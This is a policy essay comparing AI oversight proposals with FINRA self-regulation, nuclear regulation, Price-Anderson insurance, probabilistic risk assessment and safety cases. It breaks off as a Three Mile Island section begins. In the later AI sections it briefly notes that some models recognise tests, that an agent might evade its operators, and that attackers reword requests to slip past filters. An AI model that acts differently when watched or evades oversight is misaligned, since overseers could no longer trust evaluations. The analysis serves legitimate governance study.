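In general, private bodies may help to regulate an industry if a public agency has the final say. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a law that let producers propose prices but left the decision to a government commission.

Courts still disagree about how much control a government agency needs over an industry regulator. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against horse racing's industry body because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the body's rules, and within weeks Congress gave the commission that power. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case. An expelled firm may go out of business before it wins its appeal.

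Frazier examines self-regulation for AI in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He accepts that government lacks the expertise and speed to evaluate frontier models, and calls this a serious argument for giving private experts substantial authority. But he considers the argument incomplete, because self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge.

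The law allows the SEC up to 240 days to decide on a contested FINRA rule. Hassabis wants new tests about every 90 days, so an agency that took that long to approve each one would fall far behind. Congress could let new tests take effect as soon as the self-regulatory body filed them and let the agency suspend them afterwards, as it already does for some FINRA rules. The agency would need staff who could tell a good test from a bad one, and the SEC does not obviously have that expertise.

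### How much of FINRA the AI plans contain

| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Standards Authority | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes, by law | Not at first; later, to enter the US market | Membership undecided | No; six companies volunteered |
| Who pays? | Members, through compulsory fees | Mostly industry | Not announced | Each company hires its own auditor |
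| What happens to a company that fails? | Fine, suspension or expulsion | Later, its model stays off the US market | Not announced | No penalty announced |
| Who can overrule it? | The SEC and the courts | The federal government, through an agency not yet named | No government overseer | No regulator; the pledges are voluntary |

Only the later stage of Hassabis's plan comes close to FINRA, and it would need an act of Congress to be secure. The Standards Authority borrows FINRA's industry funding and expertise, at least in outline, but leaves out compulsory membership and the overseer. Gruver expects the market to push firms to join, arguing that no investor would use a broker outside FINRA and no customer would use an AI product outside a similar body. But investors rarely face that choice, because the law keeps nearly all brokers outside FINRA from dealing with the public. Many businesses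 also already use downloadable AI models that no outside body has approved.

The NASD's early years are a better guide to how a voluntary body could attract members. Dealers joined because they needed to buy shares from one another at a discount. AI companies do not need their rivals in this way, but they learned from the June export-control order how suddenly the government could freeze a product. If the government promised not to normally block models that had passed review, companies would have a strong reason to submit to it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot make that promise for the government, and their Standards Authority currently gives the government no role.

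## The Atomic Energy Commission, accident liability and the split of 1974

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the first regulator of American nuclear power, was a government agency, unlike FINRA. It had run a state monopoly on nuclear technology since 1946, mainly to make bombs. In 1954 Congress opened the technology to private companies, largely because it feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would develop useful civilian reactors first. The new law required the AEC to keep making weapons, encourage commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards.

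The AEC paid attention to safety because its officials knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry, but it put promotion first, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history. It was easy to see whether companies were building reactors, while safety was a matter of judgement about materials and machines that nobody had used for long. Officials found it easier to assume that science would settle the open safety questions than that companies would build reactors. The congressional committee overseeing the AEC also kept threatening to have the government build reactors itself if industry was slow. In 1955 one commissioner worried that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

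### The reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June, while the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House committee that he had been invited to the groundbreaking on 8 August and intended to go.

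On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to grant a "conditional" permit, which allowed the company to build but required it to resolve the safety questions before it could operate. One of the three admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily have issued a permit so early, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan.

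Letting construction start early gave engineers time to find answers, but it also made a later refusal much harder, because the company would already have spent a great deal of money on the plant. The experts' doubts were reasonable. According to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), after the reactor reached full power, a fault in its cooling system melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped.

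Congressional staff considered splitting the AEC in 1956 and advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead made the panel's reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application.

### Emergency cooling

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. The AEC had long treated the thick containment building as a final barrier that would hold even if this system failed. In 1967 its task force reported that a molten core might break through, so public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling that hardly anyone had tested. A test reactor in Idaho was years late, and the AEC was moving money from such research to the fast breeder, its favourite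 project.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor. Its electrically heated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. The researchers let the cooling water escape through a break, then injected the emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break. The tests showed that engineers could not trust the calculations that had predicted success, but they did not show that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

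The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from its congressional committee, because it was seeking support for the breeder reactor and because utilities wanted faster licences. It adopted interim cooling standards before its new task force had finished studying the problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, called the standards vague, and some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared the group's doubts. Public hearings ran, with breaks, from January 1972 to July 1973, and the AEC issued tighter standards that December. Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC's haste and secrecy gave credence to the charge that it cared more about promoting nuclear power than about safety.

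The utilities were unhappy too. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970, as the caseload grew sixfold and the staff grew by only 50 percent. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC was also neglecting its duties under a new environmental law. The ruling added about two years to pending applications.

Congress divided the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, took over safety. A separate research agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over promotion. This ended the conflict between the two duties, but the AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC and kept their habits. In 1979 a presidential commission still found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in key NRC offices.

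The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a mild form of the same conflict. It tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, and since June 2025 it has also been responsible for resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The conflict does little harm as long as the center cannot block a model's release. It would matter much more if Congress gave binding powers over AI safety to a department whose main purpose is to help American business.

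### Japan before Fukushima

Japan kept the two roles together for much longer. From 2001 its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. A separate commission reviewed the agency's work but had little power over the companies.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people had to leave their homes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). The Japanese parliament's independent inquiry reported in 2012 that the safety agency and the plant's owner, Tepco, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but the agency had not made Tepco act.

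After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare to cool their reactors after a large fire or explosion. The inquiry also found that the Japanese agency knew about these measures but did not pass them on to the companies. The inquiry thought the measures might have prevented the accident. A separate regulator had imposed a precaution that a combined one did not, although the United States had also just been attacked, which would have made any regulator more alert.

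Separation has not made the NRC consistently strict. After Fukushima, its staff drafted a rule requiring backup equipment to withstand newly calculated floods and earthquakes, but in 2019 the commissioners removed that requirement because they judged that the benefits did not justify the cost. Japan created a separate regulator in 2012, but the ministry's dual role had not been the country's only problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance, which can happen in any agency.

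### Why reactors needed a special insurance law

Insurers normally set prices from past losses and spread the risk over many customers. In the 1950s there were no commercial reactor accidents to study and only a handful of customers, and one accident could cost more than the insurers could pay. A 1957 AEC study estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Insurers offered $60 million of coverage per reactor, far more than any other American industry could buy.

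The companies wanted more cover than the $60 million available privately. General Electric told Congress it would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois unless the government helped, and New York's Consolidated Edison said it would not load fuel at Indian Point. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of federal cover and limited the industry's liability to the combined $560 million, which was 8 per cent of the AEC's worst-case damage estimate. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a blank cheque.

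In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal money with money from reactor owners. If the cost of an accident exceeded the private insurance cover, every owner would have to pay up to $5 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident had happened. By late 1982 there were 80 reactors, so these payments could raise $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, this reached the old limit of $560 million, and federal cover for large reactors ended. Congress raised the payment to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and linked it to inflation.

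The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current figures. Private insurance covers the first $500 million at each site, and 95 reactors share the next layer:

95 × $158.0 million = $15.0 billion

$15.0 billion + $0.5 billion = $15.5 billion

A 5 per cent surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. The 95 reactors are the country's 94 operating reactors and a closed one in California that still belongs to the pool, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. An owner can be charged at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

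The law also simplifies claims. The reactor's owner is liable even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, and must give up most of its legal defences after a severe release. After Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how readily the owners would pay.

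### Who pays for a careless owner

Suppose a careless company's reactor causes $8 billion of damage. Its insurers pay $500 million, and the owners of all 95 reactors split the remaining $7.5 billion, paying about $79 million per reactor. Every other owner therefore has a reason to find out how that company runs its plant. But the careless company also pays only $79 million for its reactor, about 1 per cent of the damage, so the liability rules alone would give it little reason to be careful. Losing an expensive reactor and having to clean up the site probably matter more to it. The owners did begin inspecting one another's plants after 1979, but they probably feared the bill less than the chance that another accident would turn the public and regulators against them all.

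In the largest accidents, the public bears the costs above the liability cap. Damages from Fukushima have exceeded $90 billion. If a similar accident struck three reactors at one American site, the cap would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay the remaining $42 billion or leave the victims uncompensated for it.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, but the value of that subsidy depends on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody knows well. If an accident at a single reactor did $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion would be above the cap. If such an accident happened once in 100,000 years of reactor operation, the cap would be worth about $740,000 per reactor per year. If it happened once in 10,000 years, the cap would be worth $7.4 million, several times the $1.1 million average premium that a site with one reactor paid in 2025.

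### A Price-Anderson Act for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The model's developer alone would be liable, whether or not it had been negligent, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. If the cap were higher than the developer's own wealth, this insurance would make more money available to victims than unlimited liability does now. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make companies do less business rather than take more care.

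Insurance premiums would also make companies pay for risk before anything goes wrong, which matters because the company leading a race may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, would prefer a mutual insurer that is owned by a few large developers and can borrow their engineers. Companies could not meet the insurance requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has a commercial interest in the proposal, but the argument does not depend on that interest.

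Kierans and colleagues use the same history to argue that developers should document how they weigh risks. They suggest that a federal body could certify developers' practices, with limits on liability as an incentive. They would also hold AI companies responsible when others misuse their systems, pointing out that a nuclear operator is liable for harm by third parties if its security was inadequate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that the state cover losses beyond the private layers of cover and demand security and transparency from developers in return. Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes charging developers for such state cover and spending the fees on research into reducing the risk.

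All of these plans need a way to decide who caused the harm. A large release of radiation can usually be traced to one plant, but a criminal who uses AI to shut down a hospital might have used two companies' models and a third that anyone can download. Making one developer exclusively liable would be arbitrary in that case. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also expects disputes over which events would count as insurable AI incidents. Trout accepts that insurance follows liability law and works badly when harm is diffuse or has no clear chain of causes.

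Trout is more optimistic about insurers' ability to price risk. According to a 1981 study, nuclear insurers' premiums implied a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while a government study had estimated one in 20,000. A later review of actual accidents found that the insurers' figure was more accurate. Premiums also cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so some of that accuracy may have been luck. Trout's other cases are less encouraging for AI. Insurers coped well with dangers they had recognised, even rare ones, but they overlooked terrorism, which they included in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge before September 2001. Frontier AI probably poses both dangers that insurers would recognise and dangers they would overlook.

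Another difficulty is that few companies would share the cost. If the six signatories of the White House Accord each paid $158 million after an accident, they would raise less than $1 billion. To match the nuclear owners' $15 billion, they would have to pay $2.5 billion each, and to reach $200 billion, about $33 billion each. The same flaw might also affect several companies at once. Because each would pay a sixth of the bill, it would have a much stronger reason to watch the others than a reactor owner has. But most electric utilities served separate areas, while AI companies compete directly and would not want a rival's engineers looking through their systems. Trout's insurer could inspect those systems instead, if the companies trusted it with their secrets.

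### Did regulation make reactors too expensive?

Many supporters of nuclear power draw the opposite lesson from this history, that safety rules grew until companies could no longer afford to build reactors. Too much caution about one danger can also increase another. A rule that stops a safe reactor can lead to more deaths from air pollution if power companies burn fossil fuels instead. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million such deaths by replacing fossil fuels.

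Two reactors at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania show how much slower construction became. The first went from construction permit to operating licence in six years, from 1970 to 1976. The second took thirteen, from 1974 to 1987, a period in which the NRC added requirements after Three Mile Island. Delay, whatever its cause, adds to the interest a company owes. If it borrows $1 billion at the start at 10 per cent a year and repays nothing until the reactor is licensed, it owes about $1.8 billion after six years and $3.5 billion after thirteen.

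Regulation only partly explains why American reactors became more expensive to build and why orders for them dried up. A 2020 study of five decades of construction costs, by Eash-Gates and colleagues, found that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings. Some of the supervision may have been a response to regulation, so the study does not fully separate regulation from other causes. Orders had dried up by 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed.

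Recent cases further weaken the simple version of the argument. Two reactors in Georgia had a single licence to build and operate, and a design the NRC had already approved, but they cost more than twice the original estimate. Their builders started before the detailed engineering was finished. Seven of the thirteen American reactors that closed between 2013 and 2022 could not compete in their electricity markets, mainly against cheap gas and renewables. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found in 2016 that costs had risen much less in several other countries and had fallen in some. This shows that rising costs were avoidable, but those countries differed from the United States in much besides regulation, including how often they repeated a design.

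The complaints about the NRC itself were partly justified. In a survey that utilities commissioned in 1994, 41 per cent of plant employees reported retribution by the agency for refusing its requests. Three years later, Congress's auditors criticised the agency for being too lenient and letting some plants decline without requiring repairs. An agency can waste a company's time on trivial matters and still miss serious ones, so the number of rules it has is a poor measure of how much it improves safety.

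### The order of 2025 and power for AI

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months. The NRC was soon working on more than 25 new rules. In July 2026 it proposed to stop requiring plants to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". At present, a plant whose neighbours receive half the legal limit must still reduce the dose if it can do so at reasonable cost. Under the proposal, meeting fixed limits would usually be enough. The NRC expects the change to save money while keeping doses safe, but the Union of Concerned Scientists expects it to increase exposure to cancer-causing radiation.

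Critics in Congress say the administration has also reduced the NRC's independence. It dismissed a Democratic commissioner without giving a cause, and the White House budget office must now approve the agency's rules. Some new test reactors are going ahead with safety approval from the Department of Energy instead of the NRC. The department inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, so this partly restores the AEC's double role. Longstreth and colleagues, who want faster licensing, warn that too much restructuring could slow the NRC down and make the public lose trust in nuclear power.

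AI companies are part of the reason for the hurry, because their data centres need so much electricity. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019, and its owner plans to restart it by 2028 to supply Microsoft. Writing for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that governments are using a supposed AI race to discard radiation standards without a tested replacement. They add that how much risk people should accept depends on what they get in return, and that power reserved for data centres may bring little benefit to a plant's neighbours. They also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the reactor companies they plan to buy from.

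Guerra and Khlaaf also oppose using language models to write licence applications, and call the promised gains impossible. That goes too far, since current models can draft long technical documents and check them for inconsistencies. Their better argument is that an application is meant to make engineers work out why a plant is safe and explain it to a skeptic. Engineers who haven't worked through their own safety argument may be unable to answer when the NRC asks what happens if a pump fails.

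## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and calculated risk

In the early 1970s the AEC wanted to know how often a failed pump would lead to melted fuel, but reactors had not run long enough to show this. By 1975 American water-cooled power reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without melting any fuel. Even if fuel melted once in every 67 reactor-years on average, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no melt in 200. To show from operating experience alone that the rate was below one in 20,000 reactor-years, a fleet of 100 reactors would have to run for about 600 years without a melt.

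Engineers therefore had to estimate the risk from the parts they had records for, and their early attempts went badly. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two from the mid-1960s. One used very limited operating data and could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. The other combined data with judgement, and even its most pessimistic figure implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident.

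In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a new study of reactor accidents. Some of its leaders hoped he would bury the frightening worst-case study of 1957. James Ramey, a commissioner who feared he would do the opposite, said, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Saul Levine, who ran the project day to day, wanted a tool that regulators could use. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400, took 60 people three years and was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. It listed possible accident sequences and combined the probabilities of the steps in each.

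### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and follows what could happen next. It branches wherever a safety system or a person may succeed or fail. A fault tree works backwards from one failure to its possible causes. The analyst adds the probabilities of several unlikely faults if any one of them would cause the failure, and multiplies the probabilities of independent faults if they must all happen together.

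Suppose an emergency pump delivers no water if its motor does not start (4 times in 1,000), a valve sticks (3 in 1,000) or a maintenance crew has left it disconnected (3 in 1,000). The fault tree adds these to give a failure rate of about 1 in 100. The plant has two such pumps, and either can cool the core. If they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 demands (100 × 100).

Now suppose a small pipe breaks once in 500 years. The event tree has four branches.

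| Do the pumps work? | What do the operators do? | Result | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leave them running | Core is safe | Once in about 500 years |
| Yes | Switch them off by mistake (1 in 1,000) | Core melts | Once in 500,000 years |
| No (1 in 10,000) | Cool the core another way (9 in 10) | Core is safe | Once in 5.6 million years |
| No (1 in 10,000) | Fail to do so (1 in 10) | Core melts | Once in 50 million years |

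The core melts about once in 495,000 years, nearly always because someone switched off working pumps. An analyst who left this mistake out would underestimate the risk a hundredfold, and a company that spent its safety budget on better pumps would barely reduce that risk.

Rasmussen's team screened thousands of sequences in this way, using one plant in Virginia and one in Pennsylvania as models for the whole industry. To estimate the harm, they combined possible releases of radioactivity with different weather and populations, which gave 140,000 cases.

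### Two pumps with one weakness

The figure of 1 in 10,000 for both pumps is correct only if they fail for unrelated reasons. A flood could stop both, or the same crew could make the same mistake twice. Suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both:

Shared cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

Separate causes: 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081

Total: 0.001081

Both pumps now fail together about 1.1 times in 1,000 demands, roughly eleven times the rate calculated by simple multiplication. A third identical pump would barely help, since the shared cause alone would still disable all three once in 1,000 demands. A pump of a different design, in another room and with another crew, would help much more.

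Manufacturers' estimates had been wrong by far more than a factor of eleven. According to Wellock, General Electric put the odds that a reactor might fail to shut down after a routine disturbance below one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. In March 1975, seven months before Rasmussen's team published its final report, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling.

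Rasmussen's team called shared causes of failure the most uncertain part of its work. It tried to allow for them, and found that its predictions for individual safety systems closely matched the record where one existed. The team had no record of a whole accident to compare its predictions with.

### One in 20,000

The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, that meant one chance in 200 each year. Wellock points out that this shocked regulators, who were used to thinking of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event. More reassuringly, the study also found that a typical melt would probably kill nobody outside the plant.

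The executive summary compared reactors with other dangers. It estimated that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would. An average American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in 5 billion, against one in 4,000 for a car accident. The reactor figures left out later deaths from cancer, which the study estimated separately. The car figure was based on tens of thousands of actual deaths each year, but the reactor figures were calculated without any observed core melt at this kind of reactor. Notes under the charts gave the reactor probabilities a margin of error of a factor of five either way. The study left out sabotage because the team had found no convincing way to estimate how likely it was.

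Critics objected so strongly that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel reported in 1978 that event trees and fault trees were the best available tool for estimating accident probabilities when there was adequate data. It also called WASH-1400 "the most complete single picture of accident probabilities", as quoted in *TMI-2 Reports Summary*. But it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and thought the study had greatly understated its margins of error. According to the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study*, the panel called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary's "soothing tones".

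In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. It still let its staff use the method but told them to be cautious, and many took that as a warning to avoid it.

### What Three Mile Island confirmed

Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators misread the leak and cut back the emergency cooling water. Licensing reviews had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, and the inquiries into the accident called for wider use of the study's method.

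The Three Mile Island accident supported the study's list of causes much better than its estimate that a reactor had a one in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. American reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years, so at that rate the chance of a melt so soon was only about 2.5 per cent. The accident could have been bad luck, but an estimate that was too low would explain it more easily.

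The NRC later used the method mainly to decide what to fix and inspect first, and it still combines the calculated probabilities with engineering judgement. If one valve appears to contribute thirty times as much risk as another, inspectors can start with the first valve, even if both figures are several times too high.

### The safety goals of 1986

WASH-1400 had deliberately left open how much risk was acceptable. In 1986 the commissioners gave an answer. A reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of sudden accidental death, and no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of fatal cancer in the surrounding population. About one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so the first goal works out at

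1/2,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 2 million per year

The second goal comes to a risk of about one in 500,000. Nobody can check such small risks by counting deaths, so the NRC's staff also adopted a simpler benchmark of no more than one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. The NRC uses the goals to guide its decisions on rules, but a plant does not lose its licence merely because its calculated risk exceeds them.

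The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, long enough to compare the predictions with experience. The 1975 estimate implies about one core melt over that time. The actual number depends on what one counts.

| What counts | Number | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors that melted in those accidents | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
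| All reactors with melted fuel, including early and experimental ones | About 12 | 20,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Accidents at water-cooled reactors of the kinds in the study | 2 | About 16,000 | 1 in 8,000 |

The main difficulty is Fukushima, where one tsunami led three reactors to melt down. Counting them separately treats a shared cause as three independent ones. If the true rate were one in 20,000, three or more independent accidents would happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time, but five or more only about 0.4 per cent. The longest list includes partial melts in small early designs, which are weak evidence about modern plants. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design unlike any Rasmussen had studied.

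The physicist Suvrat Raju argued in 2016 that the accident record was enough to reject the industry's calculated frequencies, even allowing for improvements in safety. Defenders of the calculations reply that operators corrected weaknesses after each accident, so the historical rate exaggerates the present danger. They may be right about today's plants, but for the period as a whole, the estimate of one in 20,000 was probably several times too low. It was still a far better estimate than one in a million. The rate of one in 4,000 is exactly at the edge of the study's margin of error, which is consistent with the Lewis panel's complaint that the margin was too narrow.

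### Risk thresholds for AI

A similar goal for AI might be to keep a model's chance of causing a thousand deaths below one in 100,000 per year. Several works that Hatz reviewed propose limits of this general kind.

AI companies mostly set thresholds based on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous field needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

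That result describes a hazard, much as the amount of radioactive material in a reactor does. The amount matters a great deal, but it is not enough to work out how often the material will escape. The word "sufficiently" also leaves the acceptable risk without a number. In 2024 Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggested a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. Companies would decide how much risk was acceptable and use that to set capability thresholds, but would rely mainly on the capability thresholds day to day because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable.

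Other researchers have tried to improve the estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the nuclear method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors trace paths from a model's abilities to possible harm, place likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record their assumptions. In a pilot study the same year, Murray and colleagues gave experts the results of a hacking benchmark and asked them to turn these into probabilities. This is a sensible start, but it relies on expert opinion where reactor analysts could use maintenance records for pumps.

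### Safety cases

A company can also argue that a system is safe without reducing the argument to one probability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as organised, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear, car and aviation industries already use them. A calculated failure rate can serve as evidence in a safety case, alongside test results and design reviews.

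*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged AI companies to write and share safety cases, and suggested that governments might use them to check compliance with future rules. A month later, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) offered a template for arguing that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. The developer describes the attacks that would cause unacceptable harm, chooses test tasks that are easier than those attacks, and shows that the model fails the tasks even when skilled people try to get the best performance from it.

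OpenAI can no longer make that argument for Astra. It has to argue that its safeguards will hold, which is harder to demonstrate because people will try to defeat them.

OpenAI nevertheless moved towards safety cases in September 2026 with its guidelines for training runs. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that AI's unpredictable behaviour at each new level of ability makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Verma and Williams (2025) raise a similar doubt in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* about using AI inside nuclear plants, where they expect it to be difficult for traditional safety cases to provide the certainty that regulators require.

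Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects more sharply to letting safety cases set the speed of AI development. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while under heavy pressure to approve, so companies could continue dangerous work with the reviewers' approval. A review before release would also not stop thieves from stealing a model, or the methods for building one, from a company's computers. Westover would slow development now, for example by keeping models less than six months old out of AI research, while researchers develop a better science of risk.

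OpenAI's guidelines address a small part of this, since they apply to training as well as release. Westover's point about false reassurance is stronger, and the 1975 executive summary is a good example of such reassurance. But that point is an argument against treating a safety case as sufficient permission. A company that had to slow down anyway would still learn something from having to write a safety case.

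### What AI analysts do not have

Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps, valves and pipes. An AI safeguard has no comparable failure rate, because its performance depends on who is attacking it. Suppose a filter and a monitoring system each miss one harmful request in 100. If they fail independently, one in 10,000 gets past both. But an attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets through, and if the company built both systems from the same underlying model, they may well miss the same requests. The 1975 study left out sabotage, which this problem resembles as much as it resembles equipment failure.

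The nuclear analysts could also limit their list of accidents, because a large release of radioactivity required melted fuel and physics allowed only so many ways to melt it. They still could not prove the list was complete. A general-purpose model has no single core to protect, and the harm might come through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an agent that evades its operators. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating its operating conditions, and he argues that applying these steps to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. For instance, it is hard to say where the boundary lies when an agent can write new software and run it on somebody else's computer.

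AI developers have a big advantage over nuclear engineers in testing, because they can run a model 60,000 times in an afternoon. If it never failed, they could be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate under those conditions was below one in 20,000. But some models can recognise a test, as Anthropic found in its own audits, whereas a pump behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. The 60,000 good results may therefore show only how the model acts when it detects a test. The test also has to resemble real use, which changes as customers find new tasks for the model.

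### The use of a rough estimate

The best reply to these objections is that people who decline to estimate a risk still act on an assumption about it. A company that releases a model has judged the danger acceptable, and a numerical estimate of the danger makes that judgement easier to challenge. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. He wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

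Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model to attack water companies. The developer thinks that 2 per cent will get past its safeguards and that 5 per cent of those will succeed:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 successful attack per year

A critic accepts the other figures but thinks 20 per cent will get past the safeguards, which gives ten successful attacks. Neither total is reliable, but without the calculation the two might have gone on arguing about whether the model was "safe". Now they know they disagree about the safeguards, which they can hire skilled attackers to test.

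A risk estimate becomes harmful when someone quotes the total without its uncertainties. WASH-1400 was more useful when engineers used it to find weaknesses than when officials used it to reassure the public. An AI company could reduce this danger by publishing a range instead of a single figure, stating which assumption affects the result most, and letting an outside evaluator publish a different estimate beside its own.

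## Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry's own inspectors

The leak at Three Mile Island, which confirmed part of Rasmussen's study, began before dawn on 28 March 1979. Nobody had trained the operators on duty to recognise it. The owners of America's nuclear plants responded by setting up their own inspectorate, and some people now want AI companies to do the same.

### A leak that looked like too much water

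The reactor heated water in a sealed loop, at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling. This water passed its heat to a second supply, the feedwater, which turned to steam and drove the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, part water and part steam, kept the loop at the right pressure, and a relief valve on top could let steam out. No gauge showed how much water was in the reactor itself, so the operators judged this from the level in the pressuriser.

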